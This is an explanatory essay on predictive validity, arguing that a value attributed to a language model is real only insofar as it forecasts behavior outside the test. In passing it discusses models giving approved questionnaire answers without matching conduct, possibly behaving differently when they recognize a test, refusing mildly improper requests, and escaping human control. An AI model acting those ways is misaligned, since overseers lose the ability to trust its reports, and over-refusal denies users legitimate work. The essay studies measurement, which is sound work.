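# Predictive validity as the test of whether a measured AI value is real

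## What is a measured AI value, and what is predictive validity?

Large language models are the text-generating programs behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. Researchers often describe them in terms used for human character, calling one model honest or finding that another ranks fairness above loyalty. Each such statement is a value attribution, a claim that a model has a certain value or ranks one value above another. The claim rests on a score produced by an instrument, such as a questionnaire, a set of forced choices or a collection of moral dilemmas. Predictive validity, a standard from the theory of psychological testing, is the degree to which such a score predicts behavior that researchers observe later or in a separate setting.

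In an early study, *Who is GPT-3?*, Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a 60-item personality inventory called HEXACO, which includes a scale for "honesty-humility". GPT-3 averaged 3.75 out of 5 on that scale, where the lowest possible score is 1. In the human reference data, male college students averaged 3.04 and female college students 3.30, while adults in a community sample scored about the same as GPT-3 or somewhat higher. The 3.75 summarizes GPT-3's ratings of ten statements and doesn't show whether GPT-3 would have told a user about a mistake in its own work.

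People who hear that a model "values honesty" usually take it to cover the second matter as well, and the psychology of values supports that reading. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable "trans-situational goals" that differ in importance and guide choices. Norms and attitudes usually concern specific actions or objects, whereas a value applies across situations. Schwartz also describes values as beliefs tied to emotion, which is harder to apply to software. *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), sets that part aside and uses "values" to mean systematic patterns in a model's responses, with no claim about inner experience. Saying that a model values honesty requires only such a pattern, but the pattern must extend beyond the ten statements.

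### The instruments and what each one records

Rating scales are the oldest instruments in use. The Portrait Values Questionnaire briefly describes people, such as someone who finds it important to be rich, and respondents rate how similar each person is to them. In the 21-portrait version documented by the German social science institute GESIS, researchers infer respondents' values from these ratings. The scores cover the ten values in Schwartz's theory: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Honesty is not among the ten, so a researcher who wants an honesty score needs another instrument, such as HEXACO. The Big Five Inventory uses 44 plainer statements, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and gives scores for extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience.

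To give such a scale to a model, a researcher puts each item into a prompt and either reads the number the model outputs or compares the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) uses the second method. Either way, the result is a self-report, meaning a record of the model's answers to questions about itself.

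A rating scale lets the respondent rate every value as important. Miotto and colleagues found that GPT-3 came close to doing this, with average ratings above 4.5 out of 6 for all ten values, including power. This is a problem because in Schwartz's theory values conflict and are ordered by priority. For example, someone who pursues personal success will sometimes obstruct people who need their help. The next two kinds of instrument therefore make the model choose between values.

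In a forced choice, the researcher describes two outcomes and the model has to pick one. For honesty, the pair might be "the user learns that the business plan has a fatal flaw" and "the user leaves the conversation in a good mood". After many such pairs, the researcher can calculate a fitted utility for each outcome, a number chosen so that the differences between utilities reproduce the model's choices. Only these differences have meaning. In the common logistic version, a difference of zero means the model picks each outcome half the time, and a difference of about 1.4 means it picks the favored one four times in five. The utilities measure how a model ranks descriptions of outcomes, and a model may rank an outcome highly without ever doing anything to bring it about.

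Dilemmas present a conflict between values as a story. For example, a user wants help writing a job reference for a friend whose last employer dismissed him for carelessness. Honesty conflicts with loyalty, and the researcher records which course the model recommends. The outcome depends heavily on the details, since whoever writes the dilemma decides how much is at stake on each side. A model that advises candor if the friend is an accountant may well advise discretion if he is a florist, because a florist's mistakes would probably do less harm.

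Finally, a researcher can skip the questions about values and score a sample of behavior. Ye and colleagues divide this work into open-ended conversations, where the model answers as it would answer a user, and agentic simulations, where it makes decisions in a role or an environment. To test honesty, a researcher might give the model a bookkeeping job in which a ledger file is missing, and count how often the model discloses this in its final report. Such behavior is much closer to what users care about, but it is harder to score and standardize, because the researcher needs a human rater, a list of keywords or another language model to determine what counts as disclosure.

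Economists distinguish between stated and revealed preferences, and the distinction applies across these instruments. A stated preference is what an agent says it prefers in the abstract, and a revealed preference is what its choices in concrete situations imply. A shopper may tell a survey that she prefers fair-trade coffee and then buy the cheapest. A model may likewise rate honesty above a user's comfort on a questionnaire and then leave the dismissal out when it writes the friend's reference. The difference is a matter of degree. A forced choice between two described outcomes reveals more than a rating does, but the model still only names an option, whereas in the missing-ledger scenario it has to carry out a task.

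### Reliability and the kinds of validity

Reliability is how closely a measurement's results agree when someone repeats it. The repetition can use the same items on another occasion, the same items reworded or reordered, or different items that should all reflect the same trait. A model can be consistent across one kind of repetition but not another. According to Ye and colleagues, models often answer the items of a personality scale consistently, yet change their answers when the prompt changes slightly.

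An unreliable score cannot forecast much, since it does not even predict the result of repeating the same test. But even perfect reliability is easy to achieve, including when the program does not have the property being measured. Miotto and colleagues also asked GPT-3 how old it was. With the randomness in its output switched off, GPT-3 answered 33, and under that setting the same prompt returns the same answer every time.

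A score is valid if it means what its users take it to mean. Much of the vocabulary for discussing validity comes from Cronbach and Meehl (1955), *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They call the thing a tester wants to predict the criterion. The tester gives the test, measures the criterion independently on the same subjects, and computes the correlation between the two. In their example, an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test may predict something the employer does care about. If the criterion is measured some time after the test, the correlation is evidence of predictive validity. If both are measured at about the same time, it is evidence of concurrent validity. Schwartz reports a concurrent result from the European Social Survey, in which more than 35,000 people completed a values scale and also said whether gay people should be free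 to live as they wish. People who gave more weight to tradition and conformity agreed less. The criterion was another survey answer, so the result connects values with an attitude but doesn't show whether they predict conduct.

Timing matters less for language models than for people. A model whose developer leaves it unchanged does not mature or forget, so a week's delay between the questionnaire and the bookkeeping job adds almost nothing to the test. The change of setting serves the same purpose as the passage of time in a study of job applicants. Researchers who apply the term "predictive validity" to models therefore also use it for forecasts of a criterion from a separate setting, whatever the interval.

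Construct validity, the broadest of these notions, is the overall case that a score reflects the property it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But anyone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. So the investigator gathers more evidence, such as whether friends rate high scorers as tense and whether scores are unrelated to career aims, as they should be if the test doesn't measure ambition.

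The model's high honesty score also has to be checked against other explanations, and the obvious one is that developers trained the model to give answers people approve of. A general disposition to be honest and a habit of endorsing honesty in questionnaires would produce identical scores.

The criterion can also be flawed. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates an easygoing patient as "rigid" partly because the man straightened a desk blotter, and they doubt that such a rating samples rigidity better than the test it is meant to check. If a keyword search decides whether the bookkeeping report "admitted the gap", a low correlation may come from errors in the keyword search.

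### What a correlation allows one to predict

Researchers usually express predictive validity as a correlation coefficient, r. To compute it, they convert each score to the number of standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) it lies above or below its average, multiply the two converted scores for each case, and average the products. The coefficient ranges from −1 to +1. At 0, a straight-line forecast from the score is no better than guessing the average, and at +1, the plotted points lie exactly on a rising line.

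Suppose that many models have done the bookkeeping job and answered the honesty questionnaire. On average they admit the missing file 70 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and both the admission rates and the questionnaire scores follow a bell curve. A new model scores one standard deviation above average on the questionnaire. How often should its developer expect it to admit the missing file?

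| Correlation | Best forecast of the admission rate | Range that holds about two thirds of such models | Chance that the higher scorer of two models also admits the gap more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 | 71% | 61–81% | 53% |
| r = 0.4 | 74% | 65–83% | 63% |
| r = 0.8 | 78% | 72–84% | 80% |

Without a questionnaire, the forecast would be 70 percent, with a range of 60 to 80. A correlation of 0.1 hardly improves that forecast, even though a large enough study could show beyond doubt that the correlation differs from zero. At 0.4, the score helps someone who has to choose among many models and can tolerate frequent errors. Hiring tests often predict job performance about this well, and employers find them worth using. The score is informative about an individual model only at 0.8, and even then it ranks two models in the wrong order a fifth of the time.

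A correlation also needs many cases, and it is not obvious what counts as a case with language models. Serapio-García and colleagues obtained 1,250 sets of answers from each model by varying the instructions and adding short biographies for the model to adopt. Other studies treat each model as one respondent, or compare the order of the values within a single model. The resulting coefficients look alike but mean different things. A correlation across models helps a buyer choose between two products, while a correlation across one model's personas shows how consistently it plays assigned personas, which may have little to do with how it behaves without one.

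### Behavior outside the measured distribution

In machine learning, a distribution is the range of cases from which a sample is drawn. Behavior is out-of-distribution when it occurs in a different kind of situation from those that produced the score. If the honesty score came from sixty statements rated on a five-point scale, another statement of the same type would be within the distribution, while the case of the missing ledger would be well outside it. Situations may differ in answer format, language, task length or available tools, and some are much further outside the distribution than others. Transfer is the degree to which a score from one setting still predicts behavior in another.

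Researchers often check a score by holding some questions back, for example by fitting a model's utilities on three quarters of the forced choices and predicting the rest. This is a fair check against noise, since a model that picked at random would fail it. But the held-out questions share their format and much of their wording with the others, so whatever produced the first answers is likely to produce the held-out ones too. A model that recognizes a question about honesty and gives the approved reply will do the same on the held-out questions. Predicting those answers therefore shows that the model's answers are consistent, which is close to what reliability means. Nobody mentions honesty in the bookkeeping job, so a correct prediction there is much harder to explain by the model recognizing the question.

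### From human questionnaires to language models

The idea of giving psychological tests to machines is older than language models. Ye and colleagues trace it to a 1964 program that solved parts of intelligence tests, and by the early 2000s some researchers wanted AI to pass every established mental test. These tests measured ability. Questionnaires about values and personality became practical once models could answer them in ordinary language, and from about 2022 researchers began giving models questionnaires written for humans, almost unchanged. Miotto and colleagues asked what sort of person GPT-3 would be and compared its profile with human averages.

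Human questionnaires appealed to researchers because they already existed, had decades of human data behind them, and produced scores that predict some behavior in people. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) say that researchers gave these questionnaires to language models because they hoped the scores would predict behavior there too. They also checked the scores' predictive power on human data, and found that people rated replies to everyday questions as closer to their own thinking when the replies matched their questionnaire profiles. These ratings are separate from the questionnaire answers, but they still don't measure how people act.

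For some years, few people tested whether the promise held for models. Serapio-García and colleagues warned that a model's reliable answers about agreeableness need not reflect how agreeably it behaves in other tasks, and they examined social media posts that models wrote under assigned personalities. But the 11 outside criteria in their main validity analysis were further psychological tests, which the same models answered in the same way. A year later, *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) reported that the structure behind models' answers was largely arbitrary and very unlike the human one, which weakened the case for assuming that evidence of validity in humans would carry over to models.

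Meanwhile, people had begun to use models for emotional support and ethical advice, and to build them into chatbots for children, where a wrong forecast of behavior can cause harm. The direct comparisons came mostly in 2025 and 2026. In the revised version of their paper, Song and colleagues list seven other studies that compare questionnaire answers with a separate measure of what models do or how people perceive them, and five date from those two years.

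## Why judge a value by the behavior it predicts?

The argument for judging value attributions by prediction has three premises:

1. A value guides conduct across situations.
2. So anyone who attributes a value to a model is also forecasting, at least roughly, what the model will do in situations where nobody has observed it yet.
3. If those forecasts keep failing, the attribution describes only how the model responds to the instrument.

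Anyone who accepts these premises should judge an attributed value by the model's behavior away from the instrument.

Schwartz defines values as guiding conduct across situations, but a researcher can avoid the argument by using the word differently. She may say "GPT-3 values honesty" and mean only that GPT-3 gives high ratings to statements in favor of honesty. That claim implies nothing about what GPT-3 will do when a ledger is missing, so its behavior in that case can't refute the claim. But it also means her score can't help a firm choose a model for its bookkeeping.

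Judging a value by the behavior it predicts follows Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 account of psychological attributes. They proposed that to say people have an attribute is to say that they will act in manner Y in situation X, with some stated probability. So a model that values honesty may still occasionally fail to mention a missing file. One such omission doesn't refute the claim that the model values honesty, just as one lie doesn't prove that a person doesn't care about the truth. It would be much more damaging to the claim if models with high honesty scores failed to mention the file as often as models with low scores.

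Even that result would not be conclusive, because Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations for a failed prediction. The test may not measure the attribute; perhaps the questionnaire measures a habit of endorsing honesty. The theory connecting the attribute to the behavior may be wrong; perhaps an honest bookkeeper doesn't volunteer problems nobody asked about. Or the experiment may have tested the theory poorly; perhaps the models never opened the folder where the file should have been. An investigator may keep the test and change the theory, but must then gather fresh data, since otherwise anyone could rescue any test by adjusting the theory afterward. Cronbach and Meehl are stricter with people who want to use a published test, who should stop when a sound study produces negative evidence and wait until somebody has reconciled the test with the theory. A single failed prediction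 is therefore a reason to investigate, and only repeated failure supports the conclusion that the score describes nothing but the test.

### Many predictions and more than one method

Cronbach and Meehl argued that an attribute gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a system of laws that connects it to other attributes and to observations. A network for honesty in a language model might include the predictions that an honest model reports its own mistakes and corrects users who overestimate its abilities, however pleased the user seems. It might also include predictions of no relation, such as that honesty is unrelated to the length of a model's replies.

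Successful predictions about very different behaviors are the strongest evidence that a measured value is real, because they are hard to explain any other way. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with the "psychopathic deviate" scale of a psychiatric questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. Its developers built the scale by studying hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later researchers found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, teenagers whose classmates thought them irresponsible, and professional actors. It is hard to describe briefly what the hunters' and actors' behavior has in common, yet clinicians who knew the scale would have guessed every one of these results. By the same reasoning, an honesty score that predicted both disclosure in a bookkeeping job and candor in a negotiation would be stronger evidence than one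 that predicted answers on five more honesty questionnaires.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this idea into a procedure. They treat every score as a product of both a trait and a method, because people respond to the form of a test as well as to its content. Reliability is the agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is the agreement when the methods are as different as possible. To find out how much of a score comes from the method, the researcher measures several traits by several methods and puts all the correlations in one table. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree clearly, and they should agree better than measures of different traits do, even when those different traits are measured by the same method.

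One of their examples uses data published in 1934, in which schoolchildren rated their classmates on honesty, courtesy, "school drive" and other traits. The investigators also measured the same traits with a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of honesty correlated with the other scores as follows.

| Classmates' ratings of honesty compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| themselves (reliability) | 0.80 |
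| classmates' ratings of school drive | 0.78 |
| classmates' ratings of courtesy | 0.74 |
| school drive in the word-association test | 0.15 |
| courtesy in the word-association test | 0.14 |
| honesty in the word-association test | 0.12 |

The children barely distinguished an honest classmate from a hardworking one, and their ratings of honesty agreed slightly less with the other test of honesty than with the tests of courtesy and drive. Campbell and Fiske called this "almost total invalidity". A researcher who looked only at the reliability of 0.80 would have missed the problem. The children may have rated each classmate on every trait according to their overall opinion of that classmate. GPT-3's uniformly high ratings on the values questionnaire raise the same suspicion.

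The problem also occurs outside paper tests. In a study of rats that Campbell and Fiske reanalyze, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel, which is about as high as the reliability of either measure. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger measured with an obstruction box. Much of the variation came from the apparatus. A fitted utility may depend on the forced-choice prompt in the same way.

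Older textbooks listed content, criterion and construct validity as separate types, and a test publisher could pick whichever was easiest to show. Psychologists later combined them into one concept. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* treats validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation or use of a score. That judgment concerns what the score means, which depends on the respondents and the context as well as the questions. A questionnaire with good evidence of validity in people therefore needs new evidence when it is used with language models.

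Messick names two ways an interpretation of test scores can go wrong. The test may be too narrow for the attribute, as when an honesty scale covers only lying for money. Or something irrelevant may affect the scores, as when students score higher on a reading-comprehension test because they already know the passage. Language models have probably read many of the published questionnaires, along with explanations of what the answers are supposed to mean, and this familiarity may well affect their scores too.

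### Why consistency and repetition cannot replace prediction

Checking that a questionnaire's items agree with one another and that the answers stay the same on repetition does not show what produces the consistency. Researchers may be tempted to rely on these checks anyway, because observing behavior takes a lot of work.

Cronbach and Meehl describe a test of reasoning in which scores depended strongly on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question. Such a habit affects every item in the same direction, so the items agree more. Cronbach and Meehl also warn that high internal consistency may lower validity. This can happen when a tester removes every item that disagrees with the rest. Doing so with an honesty scale might leave sixty rewordings of "I would never lie for profit", which would measure a small part of honesty very consistently.

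Repeating a test also can't show whether training has changed a model's behavior beyond the test. Cronbach and Meehl borrow a distinction about coaching from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, the change in score reflects something real, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Developers coach language models on a large scale. Suppose further training raises a model's honesty score from 3.75 to 4.5, and every retest gives the new score, but the model still admits the missing ledger 70 percent of the time. The training has then improved the model's test-taking, which retesting can't reveal.

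Using several instruments helps only if they can go wrong in different ways. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that indicators may agree because they share a bias or a measuring convention, so their agreement is evidence only if there is an explanation of why they measure the intended property. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test their measures against a network of predictions, and the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. The fact that psychologists have long used a questionnaire is therefore a weak reason to give it to a model.

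### Two meanings of "real"

When people ask whether a model's values are real, they may be asking whether describing the model as having those values captures a pattern that helps predict its behavior. They may also be asking whether the model contains some attribute that produces its score on a test of those values. Philosophers and psychologists have studied the two questions separately, and the answers can differ.

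In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) takes up the forecasting question for human beliefs. He starts with pictures of 900 black or white dots, in which a computer has printed five black bars and then scattered errors over them. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits of information. Sending "five black bars" and a list of the exceptions usually takes fewer. If a tenth of the dots are wrong, an efficient list takes about 420 bits, and if a quarter are wrong, about 730. Once half the dots are wrong, the list saves nothing and no trace of the bars remains. For Dennett, a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a full item-by-item list, even if nobody has found that description.

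He also makes the point with bets. Someone who expects bars and allows for 25 percent errors will win three of every four bets on the next dot. If the pattern were an illusion, that person would go broke. Dennett thinks our talk of beliefs and desires passes this test easily, while astrology fails it because nobody has become rich by betting on astrological patterns.

"This model ranks honesty above the user's comfort" is a very short description of thousands of replies, with some rate of exceptions. The attribution is real in Dennett's sense if people who use it to bet on the model's replies do better than people who don't. If models disclose the missing file 70 percent of the time, someone who always bets on disclosure will win 70 percent of the bets without the honesty score, so the score has to improve on that.

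Dennett's test doesn't require any particular structure inside the model. He contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behavior also appears as structures in the brain. Dennett thinks a pattern can arise from many small processes, none of which resembles it, and still be real enough to rely on.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and moves the mercury. On this account, correlations with later behavior are at most evidence of validity. The definition rules out any score that the attribute doesn't influence, however well the score predicts. It does allow a score that the attribute influences only slightly, even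 if the score is too noisy to predict anything.

The two accounts differ on a hiring example from Mukundan and colleagues. A system accurately predicts how long employees will stay in a job, and an employer reads a low forecast as a sign that the applicant lacks diligence. How long people stay also depends on working conditions and on offers from elsewhere. The system has found a real pattern, in Dennett's sense, in how long people stay. For Borsboom and colleagues, that doesn't make it a valid measure of diligence, because diligence may have no influence on the forecast. Dennett needn't agree with the employer either. He could ask the employer to bet on something that diligence implies and long service doesn't, such as whether the applicant checks her own work.

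A questionnaire can also be valid on the causal account without predicting behavior. Suppose a model has a stable disposition toward honesty that shapes its questionnaire answers, but its operator deploys it in a system that accepts only a number as output. The questionnaire then predicts nothing about what the model reports, because the model can't mention that a file is missing.

The hardest case is when two attributions predict equally well. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman named Ella differently. Both forecast her behavior well over the years, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. Dennett argues that even if Brown turns out to be right, Jones may treat this as one of the errors he had allowed for, just as Brown did when he was wrong about her dinner order. There may be no deeper fact that makes one interpretation the true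 one. Similarly, one researcher may describe a model as valuing honesty and another as valuing the user's trust. They agree about almost every task but disagree about whether the model will be honest when the user will never find out. Dennett can accept both descriptions as real patterns. On the causal account, it still makes sense to ask which attribute produces the score, and a user who cannot check the model's work has good reason to ask.

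Mukundan and colleagues show in a line of algebra why recorded behavior can leave that question open. Let *o* stand for everything anyone has recorded, *z* for the hidden attribute, and *p(o)* for the probabilities of the recorded observations. A theory about the attribute adds *q(z | o)*, the probability of each hidden state given what was recorded. The complete model is

*p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)*

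Summing the probabilities over all the hidden states leaves *p(o)*, whichever *q* one chose. Every theory of the attribute therefore fits the records equally well unless something besides the records restricts the choice of *q*. Telling the theories apart takes a new kind of situation rather than more data of the same kind. One where the user will never find out can help, for example, because the theories predict different behavior there.

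The two accounts are closer than this may suggest. Dennett says in a footnote that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has also found a causal power. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign, which draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The sign's meaning predicts the crowd better than its color does, and one can test this by changing the sign. Similarly, if honesty predicts how a model's conduct changes when a researcher changes the circumstances, honesty explains something about that conduct. Whether honesty also affects the questionnaire score is a separate question, which a researcher could test by training a model to be more forthcoming in its work and seeing whether the score rises. The usual evidence about AI values, a correlation between scores and conduct, is direct evidence only about whether the scores predict conduct.

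### Predictions that succeed for the wrong reason

A score may predict behavior without measuring the value it is named after. General capability could explain the prediction instead. More capable models may be better at recognizing the approved answer on a questionnaire and better at noticing that a ledger is missing. Across many models, honesty scores would then predict which ones disclose the missing ledger, even if all the models were equally honest.

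In the 1930s the psychologist Robert L. Thorndike examined a test of "social intelligence", which was supposed to be distinct from ordinary mental ability. Campbell and Fiske rearrange his results to compare memory, comprehension and vocabulary subtests. The social subtests correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, and between 0.31 and 0.48 with the ordinary subtests of the same kind. The results showed no separate social intelligence, but the test might well have predicted success in social occupations, since ordinary ability helps there too.

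A refusal habit can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a model declines any request that looks slightly improper. It will choose the honest option in dilemmas about deceit and decline to write misleading advertisements, so its honesty score will predict its behavior. But the model would behave the same way if its only value were avoiding trouble.

These cases count against careless testing more than against prediction itself. A researcher who suspects a refusal habit can look for situations where honesty takes some effort and refusing doesn't help. For instance, a model running the front desk of a repair shop might have to tell a customer that he doesn't need the repair he is asking for. To account for capability, the researcher can test whether the honesty score improves the forecast beyond what a general ability score already provides, which is called incremental validity. Nobody can list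 every rival explanation in advance, so some doubt will remain, as it does for any claim about a cause that nobody can observe directly.

A score that predicts behavior for the wrong reason also does less harm when conditions stay the same. Mukundan and colleagues point out that an association produced by a common cause can still be useful for forecasting within a specified setting. An operator who wants to know only which model will decline misleading advertisements can use the score without caring why it works. But a score that worked through a refusal habit is likely to fail in new kinds of situations, such as when the same operator relies on it at the repair shop, which is a good reason to test forecasts in such situations.

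### Predictions that fail although the value exists

A model may also have a value that makes no difference to its behavior. The bookkeeping job might require a report with a single box for the total, so that honest and dishonest models hand in the same report. Psychologists call this a strong situation, one that pushes everyone toward the same behavior. If every model does the same thing, the correlation between behavior and any score is undefined or close to zero. A test may have the same effect if a model recognizes it as a test. A competing value may also outweigh honesty, for example if the client has asked the model to keep the missing file confidential. Or the model may not notice that anything is missing.

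Each of these explanations implies something a researcher can check. The researcher can add a comments box to the report, withdraw the request for confidentiality, or ask the model after the job which files it used. If the high scorers now disclose the gap more often than the low scorers, this confirms a prediction based on the idea that the value was masked. If nothing changes, that idea is somewhat less plausible.

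Without such checks, a researcher can explain away any failed prediction by saying that something masked the value. Dennett thinks that one can refute an interpretation of someone's beliefs by forcing its defenders into ever stranger additions. In his example, people who maintain that Ella didn't believe the gun was loaded end up claiming that she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates. A researcher can guard against this by listing the acceptable excuses before seeing the results. People also have no practical reason to care whether a model has a value, such as honesty, if that value never shows in any job they give it.

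### Doubts about the criterion and about prediction as the test

The behavior used as the criterion needs interpretation too. Researchers may disagree about whether a model is dishonest if it doesn't mention a missing file that nobody asked about. Cronbach and Meehl describe two people who define aggressiveness differently, one as open assault and the other as something that includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second person that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the first that it doesn't. So anyone who claims that a model values honesty has to say what honesty implies in the case being tested, clearly enough that others can reject the definition.

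The first criterion doesn't have to be perfect, however. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot to the touch. The readings then proved more regular than touch, and a theory of heat explained why, so people came to trust the thermometer over touch. Cronbach and Meehl tell a similar story about Alfred Binet's intelligence test, which was first accepted because its scores agreed with teachers' judgments. By 1955, when a teacher had a low opinion of a child who scored high, psychologists tended to look for an explanation of the teacher's opinion. People could come to trust a value score for models in the same way, but only after it had agreed with a variety of rough criteria. The variety helps because a human reading, a keyword search and a log of the files that the model opened will each lead to errors about some bookkeeping reports, but seldom the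 same ones.

A more general objection is that psychologists don't rank prediction above other evidence of validity. The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, lists several sources of evidence: a test's content, how people respond to it, its internal structure, its relations with other variables, and the consequences of using it. Prediction falls under relations with other variables. Messick likewise holds that no single form of evidence is sufficient or necessary to establish validity.

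For both the *Standards* and Messick, though, the evidence needed depends on the proposed interpretation. A teacher who claims that pupils can spell the hundred words on this week's list needs little evidence beyond a fair sample of those words. Attributing a value is a claim about behavior outside the test, so predictions about that behavior are part of the interpretation. Evidence about content or internal structure can give a reason to expect those predictions to succeed, but it can't make up for predictions that researchers have checked and found wrong.

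Messick allows testers to skip a study of the criterion when samples are small, the criterion is unreliable or the scores cover a narrow range. These reasons only partly apply to language models. A researcher can run the same model through a thousand bookkeeping jobs overnight, which removes much of the unreliability. But there are few distinct model families, and the leading models may all score near the top of an honesty scale, so a comparison across models may be uninformative even if the questionnaire is sound. It is then reasonable to leave the question open or study differences within one model, but not to treat the missing test as a pass.

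### How well do traits and values predict what people do?

It would be unfair to expect a model's measured values to predict its behavior better than personality tests predict people's. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed attempts to predict behavior from personality tests. He proposed the name "personality coefficient" for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 that researchers repeatedly found between questionnaire scores and behavior measured another way. At a correlation of 0.25, the person with the higher score in a pair also shows more of the behavior about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Mischel concluded that psychologists had given too much weight to broad traits and too little to situations.

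Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor sample of a person, just as a single question is a poor test. When he averaged behavior over more occasions, the averages became highly stable and related more reliably to personality questionnaires. A standard formula for averages shows how this works. Suppose honest acts in any two situations correlate at only 0.20, and a questionnaire correlates at 0.20 with each act.

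| Number of situations averaged | Correlation with the average over as many other situations | Correlation with the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

With twenty situations, a pattern that was almost invisible in single acts becomes a good guide to average behavior. Mischel's low correlations are therefore compatible with a stable character. The questionnaire's correlation improves much less, and in this example it can never exceed about 0.45, because averaging removes the accidents of single acts but not the faults of the questionnaire. Even average behavior over a hundred situations correlates only 0.44 with behavior in one new situation, so knowing that a model is honest on average is of limited help to someone worried about a single disastrous lie.

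Software makes averaging easy, but researchers can easily do it wrongly. Running the same bookkeeping job a thousand times gives a very precise disclosure rate for that job, but it still covers only one situation, so the researcher remains in the top row of the table. Epstein's reply helps only if the situations are as varied as those the value is supposed to cover.

Human values also vary in how well they predict behavior. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) reported three studies comparing the ten Schwartz values with the everyday behaviors that express them. Stimulation and tradition related strongly to behavior, hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. Schwartz's theory places honesty under benevolence, so the example used here belongs to the group that predicts behavior worst in people.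 Social pressure may be part of the reason. Most people are polite and helpful whether or not they care deeply about it, but few feel obliged to do stimulating things such as skydiving. Developers put similarly heavy pressure on their models, and ordinary office tasks may reveal little difference in honesty.

Lee, Bardi and colleagues' later paper, *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, describes the usual relation between values and behavior as weak to moderate. They propose that the relation is stronger among people to whom the value matters more, so a single correlation for everyone understates how much the value guides those who hold it. If models behave similarly, a middling honesty score may be almost useless for predicting conduct, while a very high one is informative. Specific questions also tend to predict specific acts better than broad questions do, and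 the Theory of Planned Behavior builds on this point.

A correlation of 0.3 between a questionnaire and a single task is about what psychologists find in people, so a similar result for a model doesn't show that it lacks values. But the correlation is too low to justify trusting a model with a company's accounts.

### The criterion that survives

The objections leave a more modest criterion than the one in the opening argument. A claim that a model holds a value deserves belief to the degree that it improves forecasts of the model's average behavior across several kinds of situations that the original test didn't cover. In some of those situations, other likely explanations, such as capability or a habit of refusing, must predict different behavior. Whoever makes the claim must say beforehand which actions would express the value and which obstacles would explain their absence without weakening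 the claim.

To test an honesty score, a developer might predict that models with higher scores will more often admit that a ledger is missing, tell a repair-shop customer that his machine is fine, and correct a buyer's mistake in a negotiation. She would compare her forecasts with those of someone who knows only how capable each model is and how often it refuses. If the score improves her forecasts for the ledger and the repair shop but not the negotiation, she can still attribute honesty to the models in dealings with clients, but not with opponents. If it improves none of them, even after she has checked that the models noticed the problem and were free to mention it, she should report the score as describing only how the models answer questionnaires.

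## How should predictive validity be tested?

Testing whether an honesty questionnaire predicts honest work requires a claim that an experiment could show to be false. A developer might claim that, among the models her firm could buy, those with higher scores will more often tell a client, unasked, that a ledger file is missing. This claim specifies a score, a group of models and an observable act. Almost any result would fit the vaguer claim that models with high scores are more honest. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review for economists, similarly defines validation as anchoring a measure to explicit, observable criteria rather than arguing informally that it seems reasonable. Some important claims can't be tested this way. For instance, nobody can safely observe whether a model would escape human control.

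### Setting up the experiment

The developer should write down her forecast before she observes any behavior. Otherwise, she can try ten wordings of the questionnaire and three ways of scoring it in an afternoon, and one of the thirty scores may well match the disclosure rates by luck. Dell and Rambachan warn that with AI, the difficulty is no longer finding a workable measure but choosing among many that may support different conclusions. In her forecast, she should specify which score she will use, how large a correlation she expects, and what result would count as a failure.

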